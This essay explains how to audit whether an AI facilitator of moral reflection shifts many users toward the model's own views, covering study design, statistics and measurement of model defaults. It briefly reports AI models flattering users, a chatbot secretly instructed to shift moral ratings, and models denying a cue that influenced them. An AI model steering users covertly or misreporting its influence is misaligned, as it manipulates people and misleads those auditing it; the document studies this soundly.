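# Detecting directional drift in AI-assisted moral reflection across many users

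## What directional drift is and why single transcripts do not show it

AI-assisted moral reflection means using a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to think through a moral question. The model can ask what the user believes and why, point out where two of the user's views conflict, and help the user decide what to change, without having to give a verdict. A model in this role is a facilitator, whether it asks questions, summarizes or offers considerations. A revision is any change the user makes to a moral judgment or principle between the start and the end of the reflection.

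A language model's answers to the same moral question, asked many times in many wordings and without steering, tend to cluster around some position, which is the model's default on that question. Directional drift is an average shift in one direction, across many users' positions, caused by the facilitator. The usual worry is that users shift toward the model's default. This can happen without anyone intending it, and every user may find the conversation fair.

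A slight bias matters more in a model than in a human tutor, who reaches a few dozen students a year. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, says a model talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* has a similar norm, against "steering users with an agenda". But a model can appear to follow such a norm in every conversation an auditor reads while its users still drift.

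### Reflective equilibrium

The standard philosophical account of this sort of reflection comes from logic. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other by agreeing, which is circular but, in his view, virtuously so. When the two clash, we amend the rule if it yields an inference we will not accept, and we reject the inference if it breaks a rule we will not amend. Encyclopedia.com's *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes the passage.

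John Rawls carried the procedure into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Norman Daniels, who developed it further, describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* as working back and forth among judgments about particular cases, the principles that seem to govern them, and theoretical considerations that bear on both, revising any of these until they cohere. To cohere, the beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others. One of his examples is rationing medical treatment by age. Many people initially think that age, like race, is morally irrelevant, so rationing by either is equally unacceptable. Then they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race. A system that treats people differently at different ages over their whole lives need not leave one person worse off than another.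 Some people who see this revise their original judgment and accept age rationing under certain conditions.

Philosophers distinguish narrow reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to a person's existing judgments and corrects small irregularities, from wide reflective equilibrium, which also tests the principles and judgments against rival theories and the arguments for and against each. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever survey all of these theories and arguments, which is one reason to want a machine's help. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that humans and AI pursue wide reflective equilibrium together, since the AI can point out possible moral blind spots.

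When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person decides case by case which to revise, according to what seems most plausible on due consideration, as Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. The method also does not guarantee a single end point. A later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rawls's admission that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles a person settles on. It also describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. There is little reason to expect app users to be less susceptible, so whoever guides the reflection has some influence over its conclusion.

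### How a facilitator can tilt a choice without recommending anything

The running example is an invented reflection app whose users rate 20 moral questions from 0 to 10, talk with the model, and rate the same questions again. One question asks how wrong it is to eat meat from factory farms, from 0 ("not wrong at all") to 10 ("extremely wrong"). A hypothetical user answers 3 but gives a 10 to hurting a dog for fun, on the principle that it is wrong to cause an animal pain for one's own pleasure. That principle is hard to reconcile with the 3. The user could raise the 3 or narrow the principle to cover only people who enjoy the pain itself.

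The facilitator now has at least two natural questions. It can ask what makes a pig different from a dog, which requires the user to explain the rating of 3. Or it can ask whether the principle, as worded, captures what the user thinks, given how little wrong they see in eating pork, which requires them to explain the principle. A good philosophy tutor might ask either. But a user who cannot think of an answer on the spot will probably revise whichever one they were asked to explain, so a facilitator that asks about the pig slightly more often will lead slightly more users to raise their ratings.

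Even before that, the facilitator chooses which conflicts to discuss. Twenty ratings may contain a dozen conflicts, but a conversation has time for only three or four. If the facilitator brings up animals more readily than family loyalty, the ratings about animals have more chances to change. When it lists considerations, it also has to put one first and will describe one at the greatest length.

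Existing systems make choices of this kind. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for people facing a big life decision. The agent offers no insights or solutions of its own, but it sorts a user's thoughts into categories (feelings and values, outside circumstances, past experience) and asks about the category the user has explored least. The model in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) goes further. After users comment on examples of an agent's behavior, it proposes which features seem to drive their judgments and lists others they could consider. Blair and colleagues hold that people facing a new question construct their preferences rather than look them up. That is a good argument for guided reflection, but it also implies that whoever writes the list can influence the preferences people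 construct.

Slanted lists fit what OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls asymmetric coverage, in which a response stresses one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side. A response can be slanted in this way even if every fact in it is correct. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots with opposite framings shifted the opinions of moderate and slightly conservative participants without any overt call to action, while conservatives who disliked the framing tended to reject it or change the subject. The study also raises the possibility that users mistake arguments the model introduced for their own clarified views. If they do, asking users whether the facilitator influenced them is a poor test.

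### What counts as drift

To measure drift, an auditor fixes a direction for each question before the study begins: up the scale if the model's default lies above where most users start, down if it lies below. A user's drift score on a question is then

drift score = *s* × (rating after − rating before),

where *s* is +1 if the direction is up and −1 if it is down. Suppose that in the invented app the model's default on factory-farmed meat is 8. A user who goes from 3 to 5 scores +2, and one who goes from 3 to 2 scores −1. Directional drift is the average drift score of people who reflected with the facilitator, minus the average the same people would have had without it.

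The changes that would have happened anyway have to be subtracted because people change their minds even when a chatbot doesn't favor one side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 31% of those who talked with a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot reinforced their view and 59% of those whose chatbot opposed it. A large number of revisions is therefore not evidence of drift until we know their direction and how many would have happened anyway.

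Convergence means that users become more like one another, which can happen without directional drift. If two users of the invented app start at 2 and 8 and finish at 4 and 6, they have converged, but their average has not moved. If they start at 2 and 6 and finish at 4 and 8, both have drifted upward and are as far apart as before. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced strong influence with no common direction. Their chatbot had hidden instructions to lower a participant's rating of how immoral an act was if it was above the midpoint of a 9-point scale, and to raise it if it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Ratings of scenarios that the same participants discussed with a neutral chatbot did not shift. The changes persisted two weeks later,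 and participants had found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Regression to the mean, the tendency of less extreme ratings to follow extreme first ones, can produce a similar pattern without any influence, but Teng and colleagues report checks that exclude it. A model with one fixed outlook, by contrast, can move users in a common direction. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that duty-based and outcome-based versions of a model each strengthened the matching inclination in users.

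A facilitator may also agree with whatever users already think. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models may adapt their political stance to cues in a user's wording, assumptions or biography. Such a facilitator would encourage a user at 3 to go lower and a user at 8 to go higher. These shifts cancel in the average when users are evenly spread, but when most users start on one side, the average moves further toward that side. An auditor then has to check whether the shift follows the users' starting side or the model's default.

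Open persuasion, finally, has a declared aim, and people defend themselves against it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasive chatbot shifted attitudes by about 13 points when participants did not know its purpose and by 6.3 points when a notice told them. Participants who knew the purpose argued back more. The chatbot was built to persuade, so the 13-point shift is not an estimate of a facilitator's effect, but the comparison suggests that users are less guarded when they take a conversation for neutral help. Drift is not necessarily bad. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* points out that an AI that could never change anyone's mind would be defective, and users may drift because they met a better argument.

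### One conversation against 780 revisions

Suppose a neutral facilitator in the invented app sends 50% of revisions toward the model's default and 50% away from it, and a tilted one sends 55% toward it. An auditor reads one transcript, in which the user made one revision, toward the default. That revision is 1.1 times as likely with the tilted facilitator as with the neutral one (0.55/0.50), so an auditor who began at even odds should now put the probability of a tilt at 52%.

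A longer transcript hardly helps. If the user made four revisions, all toward the default, the ratio is 1.1 to the fourth power, or about 1.46 to 1. One in sixteen users who revise four times with the neutral facilitator would also move toward the default every time. Reading more carefully does not help much either, because the pig question is fair whichever facilitator asks it.

If 780 pooled revisions split exactly 55 to 45, their small likelihood ratios multiply to about 50 to 1 in favor of the tilt. A more common method uses the standard error, which is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a share near 50%, the standard error is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of independent observations: 25 points with four revisions, 5 points with 100, and 1.8 points with 780. A common rule is to flag drift when the observed share is more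 than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which for 780 revisions means above 53.5% or below 46.5%. This rule flags a neutral facilitator by chance in 5% of audits.

Statistical power is the probability of detecting a tilt of a given size when one exists. If the true share is 55%, about 80% of audits with 780 revisions will measure a share above the 53.5% threshold for detection, so the power is about 80%. With 100 revisions, the same test detects the tilt only about one time in six. If each user makes four revisions, 195 users supply 780, but the audit would need more users than that because one person's four revisions resemble each other and carry less information than revisions from four different people.

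The tilt is still worth finding. With a million users making four revisions each, it turns 200,000 revisions around.

Much existing monitoring examines conversations one at a time. OpenAI had a model grade individual responses for political bias and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Because such data often do not reveal users' values, they mainly rated the potential for distorted value judgments. Both methods can find flagrant cases, but neither helps much in detecting a 55% tilt, however many transcripts are analyzed, because that requires knowing where users started, where they ended and which way the model leans.

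### From a pattern to a cause

The neutral rate of 50% used so far is an assumption. The real rate might be 47% or 56% for reasons unrelated to the facilitator, and an auditor who tests against the wrong rate can reach the wrong conclusion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives an example from shopping. One in five products on display was sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. People using a chatbot that only placed sponsored products first chose them 26.8% of the time. People using an ordinary search page chose them 22.4% of the time, and the 4.4-point difference was small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot therefore had a detectable effect compared with random choice, but not compared with the search page, which is the more realistic benchmark.

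The realistic alternative in an audit is a control arm, a group that does everything the others do except reflect with the facilitator under test. In the invented app, its members rate the 20 questions, spend the same time writing about them alone, and rate them again. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible (2025)* argues that every treatment of a political topic takes some kind of position. If that is right, no one can build a perfectly neutral facilitator to use as a baseline, which is another reason to compare against a control arm.

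A control arm helps only if its members resemble the users who get the facilitator. Suppose the app's makers compared its users with people who had declined to use it. The users might be younger and already growing uneasy about meat. Age would then be a confound, something that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, so its effect could be mistaken for the facilitator's. The makers can address this by assigning the facilitator at random, as if by coin toss. The groups then differ only by chance in age, politics, readiness to change their minds, and even traits nobody thought to measure, and the standard error accounts for these chance differences.

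Tarvirdians and colleagues randomly assigned 128 people, 64 to each arm, to their adaptive agent or to a baseline agent running on the same language model. The baseline made users' language more uniform, with analytical wording dominant. Because assignment was random, they could attribute the difference to the agents. They chose their sample size for 80% power, but in a standard comparison of two averages, 64 people per arm is enough only to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. A shift from 50% to 55% is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so detecting it would take roughly 25 times as many independent observations in each arm.

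### The order of an auditor's tasks

An auditor who has already seen the results can nearly always find some direction in which users moved. To avoid this, the auditor first estimates the model's defaults across all the questions, which gives the model's value profile, and records the direction of the default on each one. The auditor then decides how users will state their positions before and after, what the control arm will do in the meantime, and how many users the study needs to detect the smallest drift that would matter. Next, the auditor recruits users and assigns them at random, if possible to several facilitators with different values, since drift that comes from a model's defaults should change direction when the defaults do. Only after these steps are complete does the auditor pool the revisions and test whether they run toward the default. If an experiment isn't possible, conversation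 logs and simulated users can provide some evidence, but the conclusions will be weaker. If the auditor finds drift, they still have to determine whether slanted guidance or better reasons moved the users.

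## Measuring the model's defaults and the users' positions

A drift score requires a direction for each question, which depends on the model's position relative to the users'. Both positions are hard to measure because a model can give opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, and people who rate a question twice often give different numbers even if nothing has happened in between.

### Estimating a default

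The auditor has the model rate the same 20 questions that the invented app's users rate, on the same scale. A general ethics test is a poor substitute because a model's answers to trolley problems reveal little about which way it leans on factory farming. The auditor makes each request in a new conversation because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them.

Measuring a model's defaults requires varying how a question is presented as well as repeating it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of the conflicts got differing verdicts when the model judged the same text three times. Small edits to the text changed a similar share of verdicts (7.5%), but retelling the story from another point of view changed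 24.3%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers also shifted when the answer labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a procedure that an auditor can adapt. Ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models rated the two possible courses of action in each of 20 moral dilemmas, using 24 versions of the rating question. The versions differed in wording, in the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), in which end of the scale meant approval, and in whether they asked for approval or disapproval. Huang converted every rating to an acceptability between 0 and 1 and computed

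stance = average acceptability of the action − average acceptability of the alternative.

If the ratings for an action average 0.7 and those for its alternative average 0.4, the stance is 0.3, a mild lean toward acting on a scale from −1 to 1. Estimates from different versions of the same question typically varied by about 0.14. With yes/no questions, changing only the answer format could shift the result by as much as 0.9, which is a good reason to prefer ratings.

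For the invented app, the auditor might write 24 versions of the factory-farming question. Some would be worded as how wrong it is to eat the meat and others as how acceptable, and the auditor would subtract the "acceptable" ratings from 10 to put them on the users' scale. Suppose the auditor sends each version 10 times, and the 24 version averages have a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error is 1/√24, or about 0.2, and a 95% interval for the default runs from 7.6 to 8.4. Sending each version a thousand times would barely narrow that interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns wordings the auditor did not try. Huang treated dilemmas similarly, basing the study's error margins on the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis rather than on the 1.35 million answers collected.

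The interval also shows when a question has no usable direction. If users start at 7.8 on average and the model's interval is 7.6 to 8.4, the model's default is not clearly above or below the users' average. The auditor should then set *s* to 0 for that question rather than guess a sign from a difference of 0.2.

### When refusals hide the default

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Pulling the lever was the answer in 41.5% of responses from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers without reasoning first, and in 99.2% of responses from the reasoning model o1-mini. The researchers concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge acts by their consequences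 for everyone's welfare.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four models and then varied the prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem and contained the question "Should I pull the lever?" with an instruction to answer yes or no. In the second experiment, GPT-4o answered yes to this prompt 14% of the time. It answered yes 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it, and 99% of the time when the question was "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

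The low figure came mostly from non-answers. With the original prompt, GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time and no 17% of the time, gave no clear answer in 48% of cases, and refused outright in 21%. Himmelreich attributes this to safety behavior triggered by requests for advice. Counting only the clear answers raises the yes rate to 45% (14/31), still far below 99%. An auditor should therefore report refusals and evasions separately for each wording. If a wording produces many of them, the few clear answers are weak evidence of the model's default.

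Himmelreich's two questions are not quite equivalent, though, because a person can consistently think that an act is permissible and still not advise it. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people requires pushing a man to his death, GPT-4o-mini's answer was yes at most 7% of the time under the three advice wordings and 92% of the time under the permissibility wording. Some of that gap may reflect the difference between "should" and "may". Rewordings for an audit should stay close to what users rate, which in the invented app is how wrong something is. Some defaults do stay the same across wordings, since GPT-4o's answers never endorsed pushing the man under any of the four.

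### Leaning toward "no" and toward inaction

Even a model's clear answer may depend on how the question is phrased. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared people with four language models. The models favored inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also leaned toward "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. According to 404 Media, people's answers to everyday dilemmas differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite phrasings, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Both biases appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. An auditor therefore has to test the exact model the app uses.

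The pull toward "no" can be separated from the moral lean by asking the question both ways. Suppose a model supports a policy 30% of the time when support requires the answer "yes" ("Do you approve?") and 90% of the time when it requires "no" ("Do you oppose?"). In Huang's notation,

lean = 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.20

pull of the answer = 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60.

The model mildly favors the policy but has a strong bias toward answering "no". An auditor who asked only the first question would have concluded that it opposes the policy.

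No single correction for a lean toward "no" will work for every model. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports this lean in older models, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Among the models Huang tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no pull when Huang reversed the yes/no questions, which is the usual check for this bias. But when the options had the neutral labels A and B, it favored whichever one affirmed the question, with a pull of +0.42.

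Rating scales avoid most of this but not the bias toward inaction. If all 20 questions in the invented app are about how wrong it is to *do* something, a model that favors inaction will look strict about everything. The auditor can include questions about omissions, such as how wrong it is to walk past someone who needs help. A model that merely favors inaction will rate those omissions leniently, unlike a model with strict standards.

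### Defaults in conversation

A facilitator rarely has to give a verdict, and its behavior in conversation may not match its ratings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed the person telling the story in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in 9.2% when they received only the story, with no instructions. In the second condition, they often offered sympathy and practical advice instead. Part of this difference may arise because free-form advice is hard to sort into verdicts. Huang, by contrast, asked models to state a decision in their own words, had other models classify it, and got results that tracked the ratings closely (the median correlation was 0.87). The two findings are compatible if models give fairly stable positions when asked but do not state them unprompted. The auditor can use the unsteered ratings to set the direction, then repeat the questions under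 the app's own instructions and report any disagreement.

A model with a neutral default may still be a biased facilitator, because it may be easier to push toward one side than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save, then added a short cue favoring one group or the other, such as a statement of the user's preference. It measured each cue's effect by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's probability to the alternative's. Suppose a model chooses each group half the time, so its log-odds start at 0. A cue for group A raises the share choosing A to 60%, and the matching cue for group B raises the share choosing B to 80%. The changes are ln(60/40) = 0.41 and ln(80/20) = 1.39, so the cue for B shifts the model's log-odds by 0.98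 more than the cue for A.

Among cases where a model had no detectable initial preference, 44.4% showed a significant asymmetry of this kind. The rate was 39.3% on a test of social stereotypes but only 8.8% on everyday dilemmas, which are closer to what users of a reflection app discuss. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model can match people's choices on the basic version of a dilemma but not how those choices change with context.

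Users constantly push a facilitator by saying what they think. If the model yields more easily to users who defend eating meat than to users who condemn it, it could encourage the first group more, and users could drift toward eating meat even if the model's default is neutral. A score based only on the default would miss this. The auditor can test the model with matched pairs of user statements and, if it yields more to one side, record that side as a second direction to examine. Asking the model whether a cue affected it can't replace this test, because in 78% of the significant cases where a cue backfired, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference.

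### Fixing the direction before the study

Choosing which direction counts as "toward the model" after seeing the results can create a large false drift. Suppose the facilitator has no effect, and the average change on each of the 20 questions has a standard error of 0.2 points. If the auditor picks whichever direction users moved on each question, every chance movement counts as positive, and the measured drift averages about 0.16 points. If the errors on different questions are independent, the standard error of the 20-question average is 0.045 points, so the false drift would be more than three standard errors from zero.

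GPT-4o supported pulling the lever 14% or 99% of the time depending on the prompt, so an auditor who picks the prompt after collecting user data could give the model either default. To prevent this, before recruiting users, the auditor should record the prompt wordings, the rule for combining them, how refusals will be treated, and the resulting direction of the model's default on each question.

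A default can also change during the study. When Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt on March 5, 2026, 30% of its answers were yes. Nine days later, the same version answered yes 14% of the time. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed safety filters outside the model, and recommends logging the code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify its server configuration. The auditor should measure the defaults again at the end of the study. If a default has crossed to the other side of the users' starting point, the auditor should report this as an important finding but keep the original directions.

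The default should be estimated separately from the study's own conversations, because users influence the model. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 266 people considered a controversial topic. Some debated it for at least 10 minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the opposite side, and a control group read a fixed opposing statement. With the standard chatbot, the average gap between person and model narrowed from 3.46 to 1.71 points on a five-point scale. The model moved more than the participants did, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that it persuaded them. The model's position changed by 1.19 points. Participants' ratings changed by 0.87 points on average, ignoring direction, against 0.75 in the control group, a difference well within chance. In 69 of the 84 debates, the gap narrowed without the two sides trading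 places. The model moved further in 44 of these, and the person did in 22.

The researchers had assigned the position the model was defending, and its own default might be easier or harder to change. Either way, an auditor who asked the model for its views after each conversation would partly be measuring the users' views.

### Ratings and value inventories

The simplest measure of a user's position is their rating on the question under discussion, and the model can answer on the same scale. But a single rating is noisy. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, had 1,010 people rate the utilitarian solution to 12 dilemmas from 1 to 7. The average of the 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.88, meaning that 88% of the variation in that average reflected real differences between people. By the standard formula for shortening a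 test, a single dilemma would have a reliability of only about 0.38 as a measure of a person's general utilitarian leaning.

A measured change is noisier than a single rating because it includes the errors in both ratings. If each rating has a typical error of 1 point, the change has a typical error of √2, or about 1.4, points. Averaging over 20 questions with independent errors reduces this to about 0.3 points per user, and averaging over many users reduces it much more. An audit can therefore detect a small average drift even though it cannot tell whether a particular user drifted.

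Auditors who want to know whether reflection changes users' broader priorities, as well as their views on 20 questions, can use a value inventory such as the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read descriptions of what matters to 57 people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The descriptions cover 19 values, most of which fall into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature).

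Respondents may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would hide real change. One solution is parallel forms, which are different sets of items that measure the same thing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) divided the PVQ-RR into three 19-item forms, each with one item per value, and had 100 people complete all three. Scores on the short forms correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with those on the full questionnaire, and the average reliability of a single form was 0.76.

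The forms' averages on openness to change and self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the shifts of 0.31 to 0.43 points that Rahman and colleagues found after conversations with a model. If everyone had taken the same form first, the difference between forms could have been mistaken for a change in values. The researchers varied the order of the forms independently of the experimental group and adjusted for the form in their analysis.

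Another difficulty is that some people rate everything highly. A person who rates every item 5 has the same priorities as one who rates every item 3. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts each person's average rating from their scores. But centred scores always sum to roughly zero, so when one rises, others must fall. Suppose a user scores 4 on all four groups of values, and then only self-enhancement rises, to 5. If the groups have equal weight, the user's average rises to 4.25, and the centred scores for the other three groups drop from 0 to −0.25. The user now seems to care less about other people, although their raw self-transcendence score is still 4. Something like this happened in Rahman and colleagues' main study, where centred self-transcendence fell after the conversations but the raw scores changed little. An audit that reports centred scores should report the raw ones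 next to them.

### Process dissociation

An ordinary rating also cannot show why someone has become more willing to accept a harmful act. They may care more about its benefits or mind the harm less. Process dissociation tries to separate these explanations by comparing situations in which two inclinations favor the same response with situations in which they conflict. Psychologists developed the method in memory research, as *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains.

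*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives an example in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry and reveal them. In the incongruent version, the soldiers will murder everyone they find. Utilitarian thinking therefore favors smothering the baby, but deontological thinking, which treats some acts as wrong whatever their results, forbids it. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only put the townspeople to hard labor, so both kinds of thinking reject the killing.

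The method assumes that a person responds on utilitarian grounds with probability *U*. When they do not, they reject the harm on deontological grounds with probability *D*, and otherwise they accept it. They therefore reject congruent harms with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* and incongruent harms with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

*U* = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

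*D* = share of incongruent harms rejected / (1 − *U*).

Two hypothetical users each reject 9 of 10 congruent harms and 5 of 10 incongruent ones before reflecting, so both have *U* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Afterward, both reject only 3 incongruent harms, so a conventional score would show the same change for each. But the first user still rejects 9 congruent harms, so *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75, which is mainly a utilitarian shift. The second now rejects only 7, so *U* stays at 0.4 and *D* falls to 0.5, which reflects greater tolerance of harm even when it achieves little.

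This distinction is useful, but the scores are unreliable for individuals. Kunnari and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.30 for *U* and 0.33 for *D*. People also read the dilemmas in unintended ways. About three in ten accepted torture even in the congruent version, where the benefit was meant to be too small to justify it. Averages over large groups are less affected by such noise.

The formula for *D* also fails for someone who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one, because *U* is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu and colleagues dropped five participants for giving only utilitarian answers. The participants gave these answers after random assignment, so the exclusions could have removed the people whom a utilitarian model had moved furthest. Five exclusions probably had little effect, but an audit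 with a stronger facilitator or fewer dilemmas could lose many more participants. It is safer to use process dissociation as a secondary measure and keep everyone in the main analysis.

### Which commitment gave way

None of these instruments records how a user resolves a conflict. The hypothetical user who rated factory-farmed meat 3 also believed that it is wrong to cause an animal pain for one's own pleasure. If the user narrows that principle and leaves the rating at 3, the drift score for the question is zero, even though the user has substantially revised a moral belief and the facilitator may have prompted the change.

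To catch this, the app could ask users to write down their principles before the conversation. Afterward, it would show them the conflict again and ask whether they had changed the judgment, the principle, both or neither. The auditor would decide in advance which outcome counts as movement toward the model's default. In this case, raising the rating would count as +1, narrowing the principle as −1 and leaving both unchanged as 0.

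Facilitators differ in which conflicts they bring up, so recording only the conflicts they discussed would mean comparing different conflicts in different groups. The auditor should instead choose a set of common conflicts beforehand and have every user who has one of them, including users in the control arm, resolve it at the end. The answer categories should be few and plain. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people sorting free-form advice agreed 66% of the time with five categories and 89% with two.

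The 20 ratings remain the best choice for the main result because they allow the most direct comparison with the model. The record of conflicts can then help explain how any drift happened.

### A drift score for the whole profile

To score a user on all 20 questions together, the auditor can average the drift scores for the individual questions, which gives equal weight to each question that has a direction. The auditor can instead give more weight to questions on which the model differs most from users. The invented example below uses three questions from the app. The average starting ratings come from a pilot group, so the study's own ratings don't affect the direction.

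| Question (how wrong is it to …) | Average start | Model's default | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat meat from factory farms | 5 | 8 | +3 | +0.6 |
| break a promise to a friend to help a stranger | 6 | 2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| lie to spare someone's feelings | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each weight is the gap divided by the length of the whole set of gaps, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. The profile drift score is the sum of the changes multiplied by their weights:

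drift score = Σ weight × (rating after − rating before).

This score is a geometric projection. It measures how far the user moved along the line from the average user to the model, excluding movement at right angles to it. Suppose a user goes from 3 to 5 on meat, from 7 to 6 on the promise and from 5 to 9 on the lie. The score is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) + 0 × 4 = 2.0. Moving from the average user's starting position to the model's defaults would score 5, so this user moved two fifths of that distance. The large change on lying adds nothing because the model and the average user agree about it.

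The same approach works for value inventories. Rahman and colleagues' main outcome was a fixed contrast between personal and social values,

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence)/10,

where the multipliers are the numbers of items in each group. Theory supplied their direction. An auditor who wanted to measure drift toward a model would have the model complete the inventory too and use its scores to set the sign.

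Checking whether each user's total distance from the model shrinks can miss movement toward the model on individual questions. For the user in the example, that distance is √(5² + 5² + 1²) = 7.14 before and √(3² + 4² + 5²) = 7.07 after. It hardly changes because the move on lying offsets the movement toward the model on the other two questions.

The distance between users' ratings and the model's default also shrinks when users on both sides of the default move toward it, even if their average does not change. Regression to the mean alone can produce this pattern. Defining a separate direction for each user, from their first rating toward the default, creates the same problem, so all users should share one direction per question.

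Measurement error can also inflate distances. If switching forms raises half the users' scores by 0.37 points and lowers the other half's by the same amount, the signed changes average zero, but the distances between first and second scores average 0.37. Rahman and colleagues decided against using the distance between a person's value profiles for this reason. If the auditor measures the model's position again after each conversation, the distance between the user and the model can shrink because the model has moved toward the user, as it did in most of Jiang and colleagues' debates.

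## Measuring users before and after, with a control group

Once the directions are fixed, the auditor can start collecting ratings. In the invented app, users first rate the 20 questions to provide a baseline. The software then randomly assigns each user to the facilitator or the control arm. Users in both arms spend 20 minutes on their assigned activity, rate the questions again immediately, and rate them a third time two weeks later, with no conversation in between. The auditor uses the second ratings to measure the session's immediate effect and the third to measure how much of it lasted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* followed this sequence with 20 dilemmas, but participants in both arms talked with a steered model.

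The auditor assigns users to the two arms after the baseline, because people who know they will talk with a model may answer the first questions differently. The auditor can also group users by their first ratings and randomize within each group, so that the two arms start at nearly the same average. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends this stratified randomization for trials of pain treatments, where a patient who enrols during a flare-up is likely to improve even without treatment.

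### How much ratings change on their own

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, and to judge them again six to eight days later, with no intervention in between. On a 7-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.9 points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant had reversed their view on whether the agent should act. 54% of participants made at least one such reversal.

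Most of these changes look like noise rather than the result of people thinking the dilemmas over during the week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time. Changes made for reasons should have lasted, but a rating that had changed once had about three times the odds of changing again. Participants who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings.

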